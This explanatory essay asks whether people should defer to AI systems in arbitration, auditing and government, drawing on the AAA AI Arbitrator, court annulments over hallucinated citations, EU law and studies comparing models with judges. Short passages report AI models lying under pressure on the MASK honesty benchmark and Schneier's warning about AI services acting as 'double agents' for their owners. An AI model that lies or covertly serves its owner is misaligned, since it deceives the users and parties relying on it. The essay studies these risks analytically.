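# Should humans defer to AI systems judged more trustworthy than human institutions?

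## What does it mean to defer to an AI system instead of a human institution?

Courts, arbitrators, auditors and governments make decisions for other people, who mostly have to trust that they are honest. AI systems now do some of this work by reading evidence, applying rules and drafting decisions. Developers can also test the same system on thousands of cases, which nobody can do with a judge. This raises the question of whether an AI system with a proven record of honesty and reliability should have authority to judge disputes, audit organisations or make public decisions in place of people. The question involves both the engineering of tests and an old problem in political philosophy, whether the wise have a special claim to rule, as Socrates held.

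Take a small dispute. A contractor has refitted an office and billed $90,000. The client has paid $70,000 and is holding back the rest, because the floor is uneven and the work ended three weeks late. Their contract sends disputes to arbitration, a private procedure in which both sides agree to accept the ruling of someone outside the courts. They may pick a human arbitrator with twenty years in construction law, or an AI system whose developer has published its results on honesty tests. Nobody has run a comparable test on the arbitrator. She has a good name; she also gets much of her work from contractors. (A cautious version of this choice already exists: the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator drafts awards in construction cases, and a human arbitrator revises and issues them, as AAA-ICDR (2025) announced.)

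### Four levels of authority

Suppose the system reads the file and concludes that the client owes $14,000. The figure's effect on the two parties depends on the authority they have given the system.

If the AI system's figure is advice, the parties may use it in their negotiations or ignore it. If it is a default, it takes effect unless a human changes it within a set period, such as thirty days, and the human may change it simply because they think it is wrong. If it is a binding decision open to appeal, the client must pay, and a client who objects has to persuade an appeal body, perhaps on narrow grounds. If it is a final decision, the client must pay and cannot appeal.

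Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* takes a related set of terms from the debate over military drones and applies them to public decisions, using tax enforcement as an example. With a human "in the loop", the algorithm picks audit targets only when an official asks it to. With a human "on the loop", it sifts the data continuously and issues recommendations or even summonses, which officials choose whether to carry out. With humans "out of the loop", everything is left to the machine. These terms describe the human's role but not how binding the output is. A decision that no human touched may still be open to appeal, while a default that officials can formally reject works much like a final decision if nobody is able to question it. Danaher points out that some systems rely on factors too complex for people to understand, and that a person overseeing such a system may be badly placed to second-guess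 it.

### Deference and two kinds of authority

Deference means treating another's decision or judgement as settling a matter, without deciding it again oneself. It is something people do, so it is separate from the four levels, which describe what the rules allow. A client who pays the $14,000 on non-binding advice, without opening the contract, has deferred. One who pays under a binding decision while preparing an appeal has complied but not deferred.

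The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised October 2025) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgements are reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. Theoretical authorities are more commonly called epistemic authorities, and their judgement on a subject deserves special weight because they are better placed to know. An engineer who reports that the floor is 12 millimetres out of level is an epistemic authority. Her report gives the client a reason to believe it but does not oblige anyone to pay. An arbitrator who orders the client to pay has practical authority, a right to issue decisions that others ought to follow because she issued them. The client can think her decision is wrong and still owe the money.

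Epistemic authority is relative to a person and a subject. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts a definition on which the authority must really be in a substantially better position to know than the person relying on it, and that person must correctly recognise this. An AI system could therefore be an epistemic authority on contract law for the client and not for a retired construction judge. Lange thinks that some AI systems can qualify but that few do so easily, and the conditions he sets are only partly about performance. A system needs sustained accuracy in its field, but also a continuing check on its reliability and some way for users to notice when they should stop relying on it. (Whether users should then replace their own reasons with its verdict, or weigh the two together, is a further dispute.)

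An institution can keep its practical authority even when it makes a mistake. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) gives the example of a jury. When a properly run trial acquits someone, private citizens have a duty not to punish that person themselves, and within limits they have this duty even if the jury was wrong. They would have no such duty if the jury reached its verdicts at random. On Estlund's account, then, a procedure's tendency to get things right helps explain its authority.

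### Honest, competent, impartial

Trustworthiness means being honest, competent and impartial in a role, whether or not anyone believes it. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, draws on a standard model from organisational research that lists competence, benevolence and integrity instead. Benevolence suits a doctor, but goodwill towards one side is a fault in an arbitrator, so the definition here uses impartiality. Maggetti also notes that people can sensibly trust someone in one respect and distrust them in another. This applies to AI systems, which sometimes have some of the qualities of honesty, competence and impartiality but not all three.

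Honesty and competence are the easiest pair to confuse. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test to separate them. They count as a model's belief the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as writing a press statement that would read better with a different number, and compare what it states with what it believes. With *S* for the statement, *B* for the belief and *T* for the truth, the definitions are short:

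- The model lies when *S* ≠ *B* and it means the reader to accept *S*.
- The model is inaccurate when *B* ≠ *T*.

Neither competence nor honesty implies the other. Suppose the contract lets the client hold back 5% of the price until the floor is repaired. An AI system that misreads the clause and reports 10% is honest but wrong. One that reads the clause correctly but reports 10% because the client's lawyer has pressed it to is competent but dishonest. Among the models that Ren and colleagues tested, those trained with more computing power were usually more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Those models are now old, and scores have risen since, but the two properties still develop separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that frontier models invent facts less often than before, while distinct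 incidents of strategic dishonesty continue to appear.

Impartiality is harder to check, because a system can be partial without saying anything false. Suppose the AI arbitrator gets every date and sum right, but the contract doesn't say who pays for a delay that a supplier caused. If the arbitrator settles every such gap in the contractor's favour, it is accurate but partial. It might do so because its training data came mostly from awards that contractors had won, or because its owner sells software to contractors. In *AI and Trust* (2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier warns that AI services may act as "double agents", apparently working for the user but secretly for the company behind them, as when a chatbot recommends a hotel that has paid for the recommendation.

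### What a published test can establish

Verification means gathering evidence that a decision-maker has a stated property without relying on its word. Asking an AI system whether it is honest therefore verifies nothing, but comparing its answers with and without pressure gives some independent evidence, though it is open to question which property that evidence supports.

The best models score about 96% on the public ranking for this benchmark, Scale Labs' *MASK*. The score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie, including cases where it dodged the question or showed no stable belief. Scale Labs put those cases at roughly 25 to 35% of responses, depending on the model. A score of 96% therefore doesn't mean that the system would tell the contractor the truth 96 times in 100, and a system that often dodged questions would not be much use as an arbitrator.

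The test is also deliberately narrow. Ren and colleagues count explicit falsehoods but not deception by withholding true information, so a system that favours contractors through what it leaves out could pass. To keep the measurement clean, they chose only questions with verifiable answers and avoided matters of opinion. Much of an arbitrator's work is on matters of opinion, such as whether a delay was reasonable or how much to award for an uneven floor. A more basic problem, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes, is that honesty has no working definition where nobody can tell what a model assesses to be true.

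The test still has some value, because the parties have much less evidence about the human arbitrator. They infer her honesty from her reputation and the interests she chooses to disclose.

### Legitimacy and what people think of it

Legitimacy is the moral standing of a decision-maker to decide for others. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that it has that standing. Much of the literature uses "legitimacy" for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that political philosophers call a state a *de facto* authority when it keeps order and people generally obey it, in good part because they believe it has a right to rule. Theorists in other fields, following the sociologist Max Weber, often call such a state a "legitimate authority". If most people in a survey say they would accept an AI arbitrator's ruling, that is evidence of perceived legitimacy, but it doesn't show whether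 the person who lost has any moral obligation to accept the ruling.

People can likewise trust a system that does not deserve it or distrust one that does. Maggetti treats both as mismatches between trust and trustworthiness, and considers misplaced trust more dangerous because errors then go unchecked.

### Three roles

The payment dispute is an example of adjudication, which means settling a disagreement under existing rules. AI systems might also audit, which means checking whether an organisation's records and conduct are what it claims, or govern, which means making rules and policies. A good argument for deferring to an AI system in one of these roles may not hold in another.

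| Role | Whom the decision binds | What feedback arrives | How easily a mistake can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudication | The parties, who in arbitration have agreed to it | Little: the loser complains either way, and the true facts may never surface | Money can go back after an appeal; years in prison cannot |
| Auditing | Nobody directly, though regulators and investors act on the findings | Some: a follow-up inspection can confirm or refute a finding, but fraud that the auditor missed may stay hidden | The auditor can correct a report; a damaged reputation may not recover |
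| Governing | Everyone in the territory, including those who objected | Late, tangled with other causes, and disputed | A government can repeal a law, but people have by then arranged their lives around it |

Verification depends most on feedback. Estlund's *Making truth safe for democracy* contrasts a car mechanic with a politician. A driver who knows nothing about engines can still tell which mechanic is better, because everyone agrees that the car should run and can see whether it does. In politics people disagree about the goals themselves, so they also disagree about what counts as success. An AI auditor that flags false invoices is closer to the mechanic, while an AI system that sets public pension levels is closer to the politician. The AI arbitrator falls between them, since the parties agree that the contract should govern but disagree about what it requires.

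### The argument for deference

With the terms in place, the case for handing authority to an AI system can be put as four premises:

1. The AI system decides better, or more honestly, than the people or institution that would otherwise decide.
2. People can know this.
3. Whoever is known to decide better should have the authority to decide.
4. Handing over the decision loses nothing weightier than what it gains.

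If all four hold, the AI system should have the authority. The conclusion has to specify a role and a level, because evidence that justifies taking a system's advice on a floor may be far too weak to justify letting it issue a final ruling, let alone a law.

The argument descends from one that Estlund set out in order to reject. It held that political claims can be true or false, that a few people know the truth about them much better than the rest, and that their knowledge is a strong moral reason to give them power. Estlund granted that some people know better, but he rejected a further assumption that the argument needs in practice, that enough other people can identify them. He argued that no expert's superiority is plain enough for all reasonable citizens to accept it. Danaher later adapted the argument to algorithms. Published testing offers a possible reply to Estlund, because it would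 let strangers check a decision-maker's quality for themselves. Only two people have to find the check convincing in the payment dispute, but millions do in governing, and many of them will dispute what the test should have measured.

Each premise can fail while the others stand. The AI arbitrator might be perfectly honest but misread construction contracts more often than the human does. It might decide better without anyone being able to know it, because the published tests covered last year's version or because nobody can rule out tampering with the copy in use. Schneier holds that no amount of accuracy makes up for doubt about tampering. The arbitrator might also be known to decide better and still have no right to bind a client who never agreed to it. Estlund calls the inference from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He notes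 that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Even if the parties agree and the system deserves their confidence, using it might harm others. If all small disputes go to AI, fewer people will learn to judge them, and in time there may be no one competent to hear the appeals.

"Better" in the first premise also needs an object of comparison. The AI system should be compared with an arbitrator the parties can actually hire, who has a full calendar and an interest in pleasing the contractors who appoint her. Comparing it with an ideal arbitrator, who has no favourites, never tires and reads every page, would condemn it for faults that the real arbitrator shares. The system should also be judged as it would actually be used, with an owner, a schedule of updates and whatever weaknesses an attacker can find. The parties could also use both. The arbitrator could decide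 with the system's draft in front of her, or the system could decide and she could hear the appeal. Even if AI is better than the unaided arbitrator, it may not be better than either of these arrangements.

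## What authority have courts and arbitrators allowed AI so far?

On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) opened their AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The AI system prepares a draft, and a human arbitrator decides the dispute with that draft in front of her. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), no major arbitral institution had used AI to generate awards before. The restriction to documents excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

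### How the AI Arbitrator handles a case

Suppose that the contractor and the client with the uneven floor both opt in. (If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.) The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a guide for users, describes these steps:

1. Each side submits its arguments, its evidence and the legal authorities it relies on.
2. The system summarises the claims, the exhibits and the law, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
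3. The system writes up the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties comment on it for the arbitrator.
4. A human arbitrator takes over. The system gives her a summary of each key issue, which she can edit, and then an analysis of each, on which she can give it feedback.
5. The system drafts an award. She reviews the draft, revises it if necessary, and issues the award under her own name.

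The parties see the system's summary of what they said but never its analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can catch a misread invoice but not a bad inference. If the award tells the client to pay $14,000, he cannot tell whether the arbitrator reached that figure herself or simply accepted the system's draft. Even so, parties in ordinary arbitration often see less than this. Svetlana Gitman of the AAA told Mayer Brown that losing parties often feel the arbitrator never understood their case, and the summaries let them check this before the arbitrator rules.

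Under the four levels of authority, the draft is advice and the human's award is binding. The association insists that a human always decides the outcome, but judging how far a reviewer can resist a finished draft requires evidence about human review.

Gitman also said the association had trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Awards record what arbitrators decided, rightly or wrongly, so the system may also have learned the arbitrators' errors and biases.

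The association promises that the system will cut costs by 35 to 45% and time by 20 to 25%. It gave Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) a larger estimate of the time saved, a fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, or 40 to 50%. Few parties seem to have tested either estimate. By March 2026 the system had not produced an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association now describes the savings as "early results", which implies that some cases have since finished, but it doesn't say how many cases the results cover. It also doesn't report how often arbitrators change the system's draft, which would be a better measure of the system's authority than the time it saves.

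In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) added a Resolution Simulator, built on the same system. One party to a construction dispute submits its side and receives a simulated decision directly from the simulator. The decision is not binding.

### The award that a Quebec court annulled

People who use the AI Arbitrator know that it uses AI, but an arbitrator in Quebec used AI without telling the parties. A court annulled his award in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of its kind.

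*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (Quebec Superior Court, 2026) concerns a care provider that claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for 23 months in which it had beds available and received no payment. Its contract required written notice of any dispute within 90 days, but the provider gave it nearly three years after the authority's final refusal. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

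The provider and its trade association first argued that Jeanniot had got the law wrong, because Quebec's civil code bars contracts from changing the legal time limits for bringing claims. The court answered that judges may not annul an award for a legal error or re-examine the merits of an arbitration, so even a "legally tenuous" award stands. It also noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had enforced a similar notice clause against a building contractor, so Jeanniot's result was at least defensible.

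The second argument succeeded. In the excerpts that the lawyer Sookman (2026) published in translation, the court reviewed the legal authorities cited in the award and found that none supported it. The court could not trace a scholarly article, and three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award did not exist. Jeanniot had no other authorities for his own reasoning. The court inferred, on the balance of probabilities, that he had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

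Its reasons mostly apply however good the AI is. Parties choose an arbitrator for that person's expertise and character, and are entitled to expect the arbitrator to decide the case personally. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations from outsiders. Decision-makers often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to write down the reasons for it, so delegating the writing removes a check on the decision. Clerks and research assistants may help, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning.

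Jeanniot gave a different account in an interview quoted by Mayer Brown. He said he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not verify. If so, AI did not decide the case, and "delegation" is a poor description of what went wrong. Invented citations are good evidence that nobody checked them, but much weaker evidence of who reached the conclusion. The court also had a stronger argument, that a party could reasonably believe Jeanniot would have reconsidered if he had read real cases more closely.

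In Sookman's excerpts, the court warns that a false reference, or the use of AI for drafting, will not invalidate every award, since the AI's part might be small or concern a minor issue. The court adds that on an ordinary appeal, where judges can examine the merits, they might uphold a correct decision despite the same defect.

### The South African judgment

Something similar happened three months later in the High Court of South Africa in Johannesburg. In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge, a practising lawyer sitting temporarily, ruled that they should stay, and later ordered that this ruling take effect while the father tried to appeal. The father challenged the second order before three judges. Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers submitted a list of errors in the acting judge's citations.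 Some references led to unrelated cases, some quotations joined passages from different judgments, and one case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", did not exist.

News coverage of the ruling has centred on one sentence from Judge Opperman's separate opinion, "Judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent." The other two judges expressly declined to discuss AI and upheld the order because they thought it correct. Opperman considered AI the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She wrote that if she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have held that the father's constitutional right to a hearing before a court had been breached. She then decided the matter again on real law and reached the same result. She said she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council,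 which regulates lawyers, so that it could investigate the acting judge.

Her statement on machine judges is therefore not a binding precedent, as Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* points out, though the law firm expects later courts to give it weight. India's Supreme Court had gone much further four weeks earlier. In a passage that Opperman quotes, it held that a decision relying on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not those precedents affected the outcome. Under that rule, the children's case would have started again. By contrast, the Quebec court asks how much the defect mattered, and the South African judges kept an order they found correct on its merits.

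Both the Quebec award and the Johannesburg judgment attracted attention because of false citations. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, written after the Quebec ruling, raises the question of how anyone would detect too much reliance on AI without such errors. Detection gets harder as models invent fewer facts. An arbitrator who lets a good system decide the whole case may leave less evidence of it than one who reasons for himself and uses a poor tool to find citations. Webber Wentzel add that judges' deliberations are confidential, so a losing party can hardly ever obtain proof.

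A duty to disclose AI use would help, but courts have mostly not accepted one. Guidance for judges in England and Wales says they generally need not describe their preparatory work, and New Zealand's says explicitly that they need not disclose using a chatbot. The Council of Europe's guidelines of December 2025 say instead that parties have a right to know which parts of a decision generative AI assisted with. The law firm Webber Wentzel found no binding rule anywhere that requires judges to disclose AI use. South Africa may adopt one. According to press reports, a draft policy there would require judges to name the tool and describe any material contribution it made.

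### How far consent can go

Private arbitration leaves more room for AI than a court does, because the parties can agree on the procedure. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls writing the first draft of an arbitrator's award as a trainee lawyer in 1999, following the arbitrator's directions. The losing company went to court, arguing that the arbitrator had delegated his decision to a clerk. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the claim, because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. The test was whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgement. Milo concludes that parties who give informed consent can also let AI take a more substantial part.

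Whether parties can remove the human arbitrator altogether depends on the country. France's code of civil procedure allows only natural persons to be arbitrators, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes, so a French court could annul an award that a machine had in fact decided. US law is unsettled. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which seems to favour parties who choose a machine. But Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that enforcement is questionable if no human signs off on the award.

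American courts have not yet decided whether arbitrators may use AI to decide cases. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant alleged that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide his case. A federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, doubts that one hallucinated citation would be enough to overturn an American award, because the Federal Arbitration Act allows so few grounds for doing so. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Horton thinks a categorical state ban could conflict with federal law, which protects the basic features of arbitration from state interference.

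### The European rules

The European Union regulates the tool as well as the person using it. Its AI Act classifies systems as "high-risk" if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or to do similar work in alternative dispute resolution. A product like the AI Arbitrator would qualify if the association offered it in Europe. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* likewise interprets the Act's strict requirements as applying to automated decision-making in arbitration. High-risk systems are permitted, but their providers must manage risks, keep records, design for human oversight and declare how accurate the system is. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain a human activity.

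These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. So a homeowner in dispute with a builder could agree to an automated ruling and keep the right to bring in a human afterwards. A company in the same position has no such right, because the GDPR protects only natural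 persons.

A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human signs it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. It held that the score itself counts as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it to decide whether to grant credit. The same argument might apply to an arbitrator who routinely signed whatever an AI system drafted. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 slightly by clarifying that a contract can justify an automated decision even if a human could have made it.

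### The "robot judges" of Estonia and China

Estonia and China are often cited as countries that have already gone further. In 2022 the Estonian Ministry of Justice denied a 2019 report in *Wired*, still repeated today, that the country was designing a "robot judge" for small claims of up to €7,000. The ministry said that no such project had existed. It was looking for ways to automate procedural steps, including some in the fast track for undisputed debts. A debtor who objects to a payment order leaves that track, so an order there resembles a default judgment more than a ruling on a dispute.

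China's courts use far more AI, but they haven't given it the power to decide cases. The virtual judge that the Beijing Internet Court presented in 2019, with a synthetic face and voice, handled routine enquiries from litigants. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest, issued an opinion stating that AI must not decide cases in place of judges however far the technology advances, that its output is for reference only, and that judges remain responsible for their decisions. The same opinion encourages software that warns when a judgment departs from the outcomes of similar cases. The warning is formally advice, but a judge whose superiors also see it may find it risky to ignore, which would give the system more authority in practice than it has under the rules.

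### Why accuracy counts for so little

Across these countries, whether the law permits a use of AI depends mainly on whether the parties agreed to it, whether they knew about it, and whether a human exercised judgement. Accuracy matters less. The EU requires high-risk tools to be accurate, but no level of accuracy gives them the right to decide. The Canadian Judicial Council, in guidance that the Quebec court relied on, forbids judges to delegate decisions to computer programs "regardless of their capabilities". Even if the AI Arbitrator's developers proved that it decides better than human arbitrators, it would still have no authority to issue an award alone.

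One defence of this pattern is that the law treats human arbitrators in the same way. Nobody has to show an error rate before sitting as an arbitrator, and a court reviewing an award can ask whether the parties got the procedure they chose but not whether the award is correct. If judges excused secret delegation because the AI was accurate, they would have to examine the merits of disputes that the parties had taken to arbitration to keep judges from deciding. An AI that is accurate on average may also be wrong in a particular case. The losing party wants reasons that a person takes responsibility for, and if the person responsible was careless, a regulator can investigate them, as Opperman asked one to do.

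The objection to this pattern is that it can protect worse decisions. The Quebec court would have left a human's legal error alone, but it annulled a defensible result because of how the arbitrator had supported it. The care provider's dispute began in 2021 and went to a new arbitrator five years later, with more fees to pay. Some of the court's reasons for caution also rest on an outdated view of the technology. The court described computer programs as following programmed logic to a predetermined result, which fits a tax calculator better than a language model. It also worried that the public would lose confidence in rulings by an "opaque machine", but this concerns only perceived legitimacy.

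The complaint has little force against the rule on hidden delegation. Parties who choose an arbitrator for her experience have not agreed to a substitute, however good, just as a patient who chooses a surgeon has not agreed to an unannounced colleague with better results. The complaint is much stronger where both sides know what the system is, have seen its record and want its decision without paying a human to sign it. A French court could still annul their award, and an American court might refuse to enforce it. In a $20,000 dispute over a floor, the parties may be unable to afford a ruling if they have to pay a human arbitrator, and a law that requires one in such cases needs some evidence that her review improves the decision.

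## Do AI systems decide cases better than human judges?

The best current models apply a clear rule to agreed facts more reliably than federal judges do. Nobody has shown that these models decide ordinary disputes better, partly because lawyers disagree about what "better" would mean. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago, who gave language models cases that other researchers had given to judges.

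### A war crimes appeal

The first case was a simulated appeal based on a real prosecution at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had given it to 31 US federal judges. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one. Separately, the researchers varied whether an earlier ruling, a fairly weak precedent, supported the lower court's decision or went against it. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In fact it had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. (With 31 judges spread over four versions of the case, only a large effect would have shown up.)

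Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the same appeal and found the opposite pattern. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had also behaved this way. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model act more like a judge, using methods such as asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

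This experiment measured what influenced the decisions, but it had no standard for judging which decisions were correct. It can therefore show that GPT-4o was more legalistic than the judges, but not that GPT-4o was right more often.

### A car accident across state lines

The second experiment did have an answer key. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a fictitious car accident case in which they first had to decide which state's law applied. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. The choice affected how much could be awarded, because one state's law capped damages.

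Each judge was asked to imagine sitting in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs, while South Dakota has a standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which in this case was the parties' home state. So if two Nebraskans crashed in Kansas, a judge in Wyoming should apply Kansas law and a judge in South Dakota should apply Nebraska law. The judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard.

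In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the problem to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result every time. By their count, the judges had reached it 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

Klerman and Spamann decided which answers were correct from their own reading of the two states' doctrines, and Posner and Saran kept their definition of an error as a departure from the law. Posner and Saran concede that under a standard, a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using discretion that the standard grants. In South Dakota, which has a standard, judges tended to apply the law of the place of the accident anyway, according to Spamann and Klerman's summary of their study, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, published by Lutzi (2023). The standard tells judges to weigh the place of injury among other factors, so some of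 those errors are open to argument. The same argument does not apply to the nearly one quarter of Wyoming judges who departed from the law, because Wyoming's rule left them nothing to weigh.

GPT-5's perfect score comes from a handful of versions of one problem, which did not require deciding whether a witness was lying. Running the model again does not add new problems. Klerman and Spamann's paper had been public since 2021, so the answer may have been in the model's training data. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, who normally do much of this kind of analysis for them.

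### How much human judges disagree

For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent identical files to 50 federal judges and asked what sentence each would give. In one extortion case the answers ran from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Actual decisions vary just as widely. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami had granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%. The judges heard different applicants, but that is very unlikely to account for a gap that size.

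If there is a right answer in such cases, many judges are missing it, though we can't tell which ones from their disagreement alone. An AI system that treated like cases alike would stop outcomes from depending on which judge is assigned, but it might also be wrong in the same way every time. If one system heard every asylum claim in a country, a single bias would affect every applicant, whereas a harsh judge affects only the people assigned to her.

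Bail decisions offer a firmer test because they rest partly on a prediction that later events can confirm or refute. New York law required judges to consider whether a defendant would return to court. In the best-known study of those decisions, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The study is now dated, since it used decision trees and predates modern language models.

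Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so the researchers used the differences between judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and used the algorithm to choose the riskiest of them to jail in a simulation, until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. They then counted how many of the remaining defendants had failed to appear. In these simulations, using the algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

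Later work has mostly supported the finding that judges mispredict risk, but has lowered expectations of how much algorithms will help. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) used weaker assumptions and still found that at least 20% of New York judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear. But *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that after Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score, releases rose only slightly, and the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better. An algorithm's advantage in a simulation is therefore weak evidence of how much it would improve decisions in a court where judges may ignore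 it.

### Is following the law the whole job?

Legal scholars call a judge who decides strictly by the legal rules a formalist. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) lists the signs of formalism that scholars look for in Central and Eastern European courts, including heavy reliance on the text of statutes, a preference for the most specific rule over broad principles, and the exclusion of outside considerations such as efficiency or justice. GPT-4o and GPT-5 fit this description well.

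A formalist would conclude from the experiments that the models decide cases better than judges do. People can read a rule before they act and plan around it, and a judge who bends it for one party does so at the other's expense. Many judges see their own work this way. In a conversation with Rapoport, a law professor, the bankruptcy judge Norton explains what she does when the law compels her to create a bad precedent: "I will hold my nose and do it." She might add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider.

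In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran instead suggest that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. No legislature foresees every case. Suppose the office contract gives the contractor seven days to report a delay in writing, but she instead telephones the client the same afternoon from a hospital bed. She would lose her claim on a strict reading, but many people would want a judge to allow it.

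Their main evidence that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals is weak. They argue that it decides cases like the students, who would make worse judges than professionals. Posner repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, when he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But experienced judges are better than students at many things, such as running a trial and spotting a bad witness, so they could be better overall and still be worse at ignoring what they ought to ignore.

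The judges' behaviour also fits the defence of discretion badly. In the war crimes case, they responded to legally irrelevant details that Spamann and Klöhn had chosen to portray the defendant. Their written reasons did not mention these details, but discussed the precedent, which had made no measurable difference, and other legal and policy points. If a judge departs from a rule for the sake of justice and says so, an appeal court can consider whether she was right. These judges either didn't know what had influenced them or didn't include it in their reasons.

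The car accident case gives slightly more support to the defence of judicial discretion. Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy there, but many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Some may have thought the cap unjust and others may have got the law wrong, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. To show that discretion improves decisions, researchers would need to compare cases where the rule clearly gives a bad result with cases where it doesn't, and find that judges depart from the rule mainly when the result would be bad. Neither experiment was designed to test this.

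A judge also doesn't always have to choose between rules and mercy, because the law contains its own exceptions. Many legal systems would let the contractor argue that the client had waived written notice or was acting in bad faith. A formalist that knows those doctrines can rule for her and still follow the law. Posner attributes the models' rigidity to their learning from judicial opinions. On that account, GPT-5 decides cases the way judges claim to, because opinions tell what he calls the "official story", in which the result follows from the law, and leave out whatever else influenced the judge.

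### Can a statistical system reason about law?

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that AI judges would be undesirable even if they were accurate. An AI system might predict perfectly how a good judge would decide, but its prediction would be based on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than legal reasons.

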